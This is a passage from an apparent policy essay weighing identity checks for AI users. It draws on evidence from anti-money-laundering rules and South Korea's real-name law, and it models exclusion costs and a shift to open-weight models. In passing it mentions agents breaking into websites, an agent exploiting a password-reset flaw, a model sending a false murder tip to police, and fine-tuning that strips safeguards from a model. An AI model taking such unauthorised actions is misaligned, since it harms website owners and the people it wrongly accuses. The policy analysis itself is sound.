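More recent research has not found harm prevented on that scale. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, see no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive, but they find that the system helps the police pursue criminal enterprises. The reports that US banks file on suspicious transactions often give investigators extra details or corroborate what they already have, according to the summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any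 Value?* (2025). Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that FATF assessments of countries increased the detection of money laundering cases by 31% but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud.

So the rules seem to help investigators after a crime much more than they prevent crime. When the user is innocent, any benefit also comes afterwards, but an honest bookkeeper's file gives the police only a way to find her, because it contains no lies or odd transfers for them to use.

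Banking also provides the best evidence of false assurance. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) notes that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme had remained adequate on paper. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise. In April 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime bureau proposed judging banks more by outcomes and less by procedure, but it also proposed fewer enforcement actions, which could weaken the effect of the change.

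An AI company could fail in the same way, keeping a complete file on every customer while its agents break into websites. A regulator could guard against this by borrowing the method of the shell company experiment. It would open an ordinary account, have an agent misbehave on a website the regulator owns, report the incident as a victim would, and time how long the company takes to stop the agent and reach the account holder. A company with excellent customer files would still fail if it couldn't search its logs.

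### South Korea's real-name law

A South Korean law that took effect in 2007 required people to verify their identity before posting on large websites, and later covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, explains that politicians wanted to curb libel and abuse after several celebrities killed themselves, reportedly because of malicious comments.

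The effect was small, at least in the regulator's own figures. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on internet forums in 2007 and that the share fell by 0.9 percentage points in 2008. That is a relative drop of about 6%. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know how much of the drop the law caused. Results from one leading discussion forum were more favourable to the law: abusive behaviour fell, most of all among heavy posters, and an early drop in participation didn't last.

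South Korea's law requiring websites to check users' names was easy to avoid. When it began to apply to YouTube in 2009, Google disabled uploads and comments for South Korea instead of complying, and users restored them by changing their country setting.

The costs of South Korea's real-name law outweighed its benefits. In 2011 hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from SK Communications, which ran two of the most popular sites. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the law made the breach worse. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. The judges found that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that they also found it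 had done little to reduce anonymous defamation.

The benefit is even less likely to carry over to misaligned AI. Koreans who had to give their names could decide to be more polite, but the bookkeeper can't decide how well her agent behaves, beyond setting it up carefully. The drawbacks carry over more easily, because people ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and political views, and some would stop if their passport were attached to the conversation.

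Checks on people who run agents would be easier to defend than checks on people who chat, because agents act on other people's property. South Korean courts have drawn similar distinctions since 2012. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* describes a later decision that allowed identity checks on message boards run by public institutions. But in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the Constitutional Court of Korea rejected identity checks for political comments on news sites.

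### Who bears the cost

Identity checks can keep people who can't easily prove who they are from getting a bank account. According to McKenzie, many banks have worked out that a person without a driving licence will probably be a troublesome and unprofitable customer. Many such people are poor or lack immigration papers. The law would often allow the bank to accept other evidence, but its staff turn them away and blame the government. Whole countries can face a similar problem. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan has trouble getting international finance because it can't meet FATF's recommendations.

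AI companies would have the same incentive. Suppose a machine can check most passports for almost nothing, but an unusual document needs a human review that costs 30, and a small customer brings in a profit of 20 a year. A company that expects to keep such customers for only a year will refuse those whose documents the machine can't read. A bookkeeper in Juba would lose access to the agent, although she is no more likely to have an accident with it than a bookkeeper in Toronto.

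Storing identity documents creates a risk even for people who pass the checks. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026), an article that campaigns against these laws, describes a 2025 theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Criminals bribed customer support workers to get customers' account balances and images of their identity documents. No passwords leaked, and the company put the number affected at under 1% of its monthly users, but victims can't change their dates of birth as they could a password.

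European and American rules require banks to keep identification records for five years after a customer leaves. If AI companies had to do the same but deleted their logs after 30 days, the identification records that could be used against the bookkeeper would be kept about sixty times as long as the logs that could clear her.

Technical measures can address much of this. A company can keep the result of a check and throw away the scan, or rely on a specialist that vouches for the customer without passing on her name. Accounts can then carry a pseudonym, with the name held separately, as in China's split-record system. Someone still has to hold the name, so the risk of a breach becomes smaller and more concentrated.

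Supporters also argue that the rules would add less friction if they covered only powerful agents. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, a check takes each of them ten minutes, and the provider wrongly refuses 5% of those it checks. Checking everyone would take almost 1.7 million hours and shut out 500,000 people. Checking only the 2% of customers with the most powerful agents would take about 33,000 hours and shut out 10,000.

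A threshold based on the model's ability works well against misuse, because a criminal who wants to attack a power grid needs a powerful model. It works less well against accidents. A small Anthropic model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the bookkeeper's agent had only a browser and one password. A threshold based on what the agent can reach, such as payments or other people's systems, would catch more of the accidents. But it would also cover many ordinary office agents, so much of the saving would disappear.

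Figures from AI companies would be more useful here than comparisons with banks. The important ones are the share of honest applicants a company refuses, the share who give up halfway, and where both groups go next. A government that required identity checks could also require companies to publish these figures.

### Models without a provider

Some of the people who leave will run an open-weight model. If the bookkeeper runs one on her own computer, identity rules for AI companies don't apply to her. Ansari excludes this kind of use from the ratings in his survey of ways to govern deployed models, and treats it as a gap in coverage.

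Open weights don't always mean that there is no provider, however, because many people use these models through a hosting company or on a rented server. What survives depends on the arrangement:

| How she runs the model | Who has her account | Who has the log | Who can warn her of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, for a while | The developer |
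| An open-weight model at a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, if it keeps one | The hosting company, once it hears of the fault |
| An open-weight model on a rented server | The cloud company | Only she does | The cloud company, but it may not know which model she runs |
| An open-weight model on her own computer | Nobody | Only she does | Nobody directly |

Rules could therefore cover hosting companies, and perhaps cloud companies, but not her own computer. A complete register of open-weight models would be hard to maintain, and it wouldn't show who had downloaded them. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models of all kinds on Hugging Face alone in a 2024 article.

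The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. Vetting users of hosted models therefore covers the most capable systems, but it restricts access to any given ability only until an open-weight model has it too. That delay can help against a dangerous new hacking skill because it gives defenders time to fix their software. It matters less for accidents, since an agent doesn't need the best current model to exploit a badly built password-reset page.

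Open-weight models are also a problem for the sceptic's alternative, which is to put the controls on the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the weights) removes controls inside a model, although controls outside it can persist. A provider that releases the weights loses its monitoring as well as its customer list.

But an innocent user like the bookkeeper isn't trying to remove safeguards. She will probably run the model as she found it, with whatever safety training the developer gave it and whatever limits the agent software sets by default. So for honest users, controls that come with the download still work, unlike identity checks. A developer can test how the model handles a failed login before releasing the weights, and the makers of agent software can ship it with permission limits switched on. This supports the sceptic's view that the model and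 its settings should come first.

Identity checks could even increase accidents by pushing honest people towards models that nobody monitors. The earlier harm formula assumed that people whom a provider refuses stop using AI. Suppose instead that a share s of them switch to an open-weight model, where accidents are r times as likely. The harm from misaligned agents is then

$$A\,(1 - f + f s r)$$

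where A is the harm without any check and f is the share of honest use that the check turns away. The check increases this harm whenever s times r is greater than 1. If half of the refused users switch, that happens when the open-weight model is more than twice as accident-prone. With A at 80, f at 5% and r at 3, the harm goes up from 80 to 82 instead of down to 76.

It isn't obvious that r is greater than 1. A model that nobody monitors has less to stop it, but a somewhat weaker model may also fail to find the flaw in the portal. People who give up because the check annoys them should also count in f, and they may well outnumber those the provider refuses. A quick check that is rarely wrong keeps f small and the whole effect minor, which is a good reason to treat convenience as part of safety.

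### What a passport adds to an account

A provider without any identity rules already has an email address, internet addresses, a payment record and, for a while, a log of what the agent did for most paying customers. If the customer paid by card, the bank that issued it has usually identified her, because, as McKenzie notes, KYC applies to credit card accounts too. So a supplier with a court order could get the card details from the provider and then the name from the bank. This takes an extra legal request, and more time if the bank is abroad, but the provider doesn't have to see her passport.

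Identifying customers through their payments fails for free accounts and many prepaid cards, and when a reseller paid the bill or the card was stolen. A passport check is most useful in these cases, and a provider could limit it to customers whose payments don't identify them.

Whether verifying all honest customers is worthwhile depends partly on the cost. Suppose a provider checks a million of them at a cost of 2 each, and their agents cause 1,000 harmful accidents a year. In the earlier tracing example, verification raised the chance of reaching an honest customer by 0.045. The provider would therefore reach 45 more customers in the first year, at a cost of about 44,000 each. That may be worthwhile if each accident costs a million, but hardly if the victims mostly need someone to delete some invoices. If a check stays valid for five years, the cost per customer reached falls to about 9,000.

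When users are innocent, a provider can check far fewer people by asking for identification only after an accident. In the same example, the provider finds the account in 450 of the 1,000 cases and can already reach the people behind 360 of them. It could suspend the other 90 accounts until their owners prove who they are. A criminal would abandon the account, but an honest bookkeeper who needs her agent for work would probably respond. If half of the 90 owners responded, the provider would again reach 45 more people, after checking at most 90 customers instead of a million.

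Waiting until after an accident to check a customer's identity works less well if she has already stopped using the service. It may also fail if she expects a large claim for damages, since even an honest person may prefer not to be found. Both problems are worse for serious accidents, so the case for checking identity in advance is strongest for deployers whose agents could do more damage than the deployers could pay for.

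Checking users in advance also helps a provider stop careless people from running powerful agents again after it bans them, which ordinary account records can't easily do. Suppose a provider closes a deployer's account because she let three agents run without limits. She can be back the same afternoon with another email address and another card, and the provider will treat her as new. To enforce the ban, the provider has to recognise her when she returns. A permanent pseudonymous number for each person would be enough, but only if somebody has verified once that she has just one.
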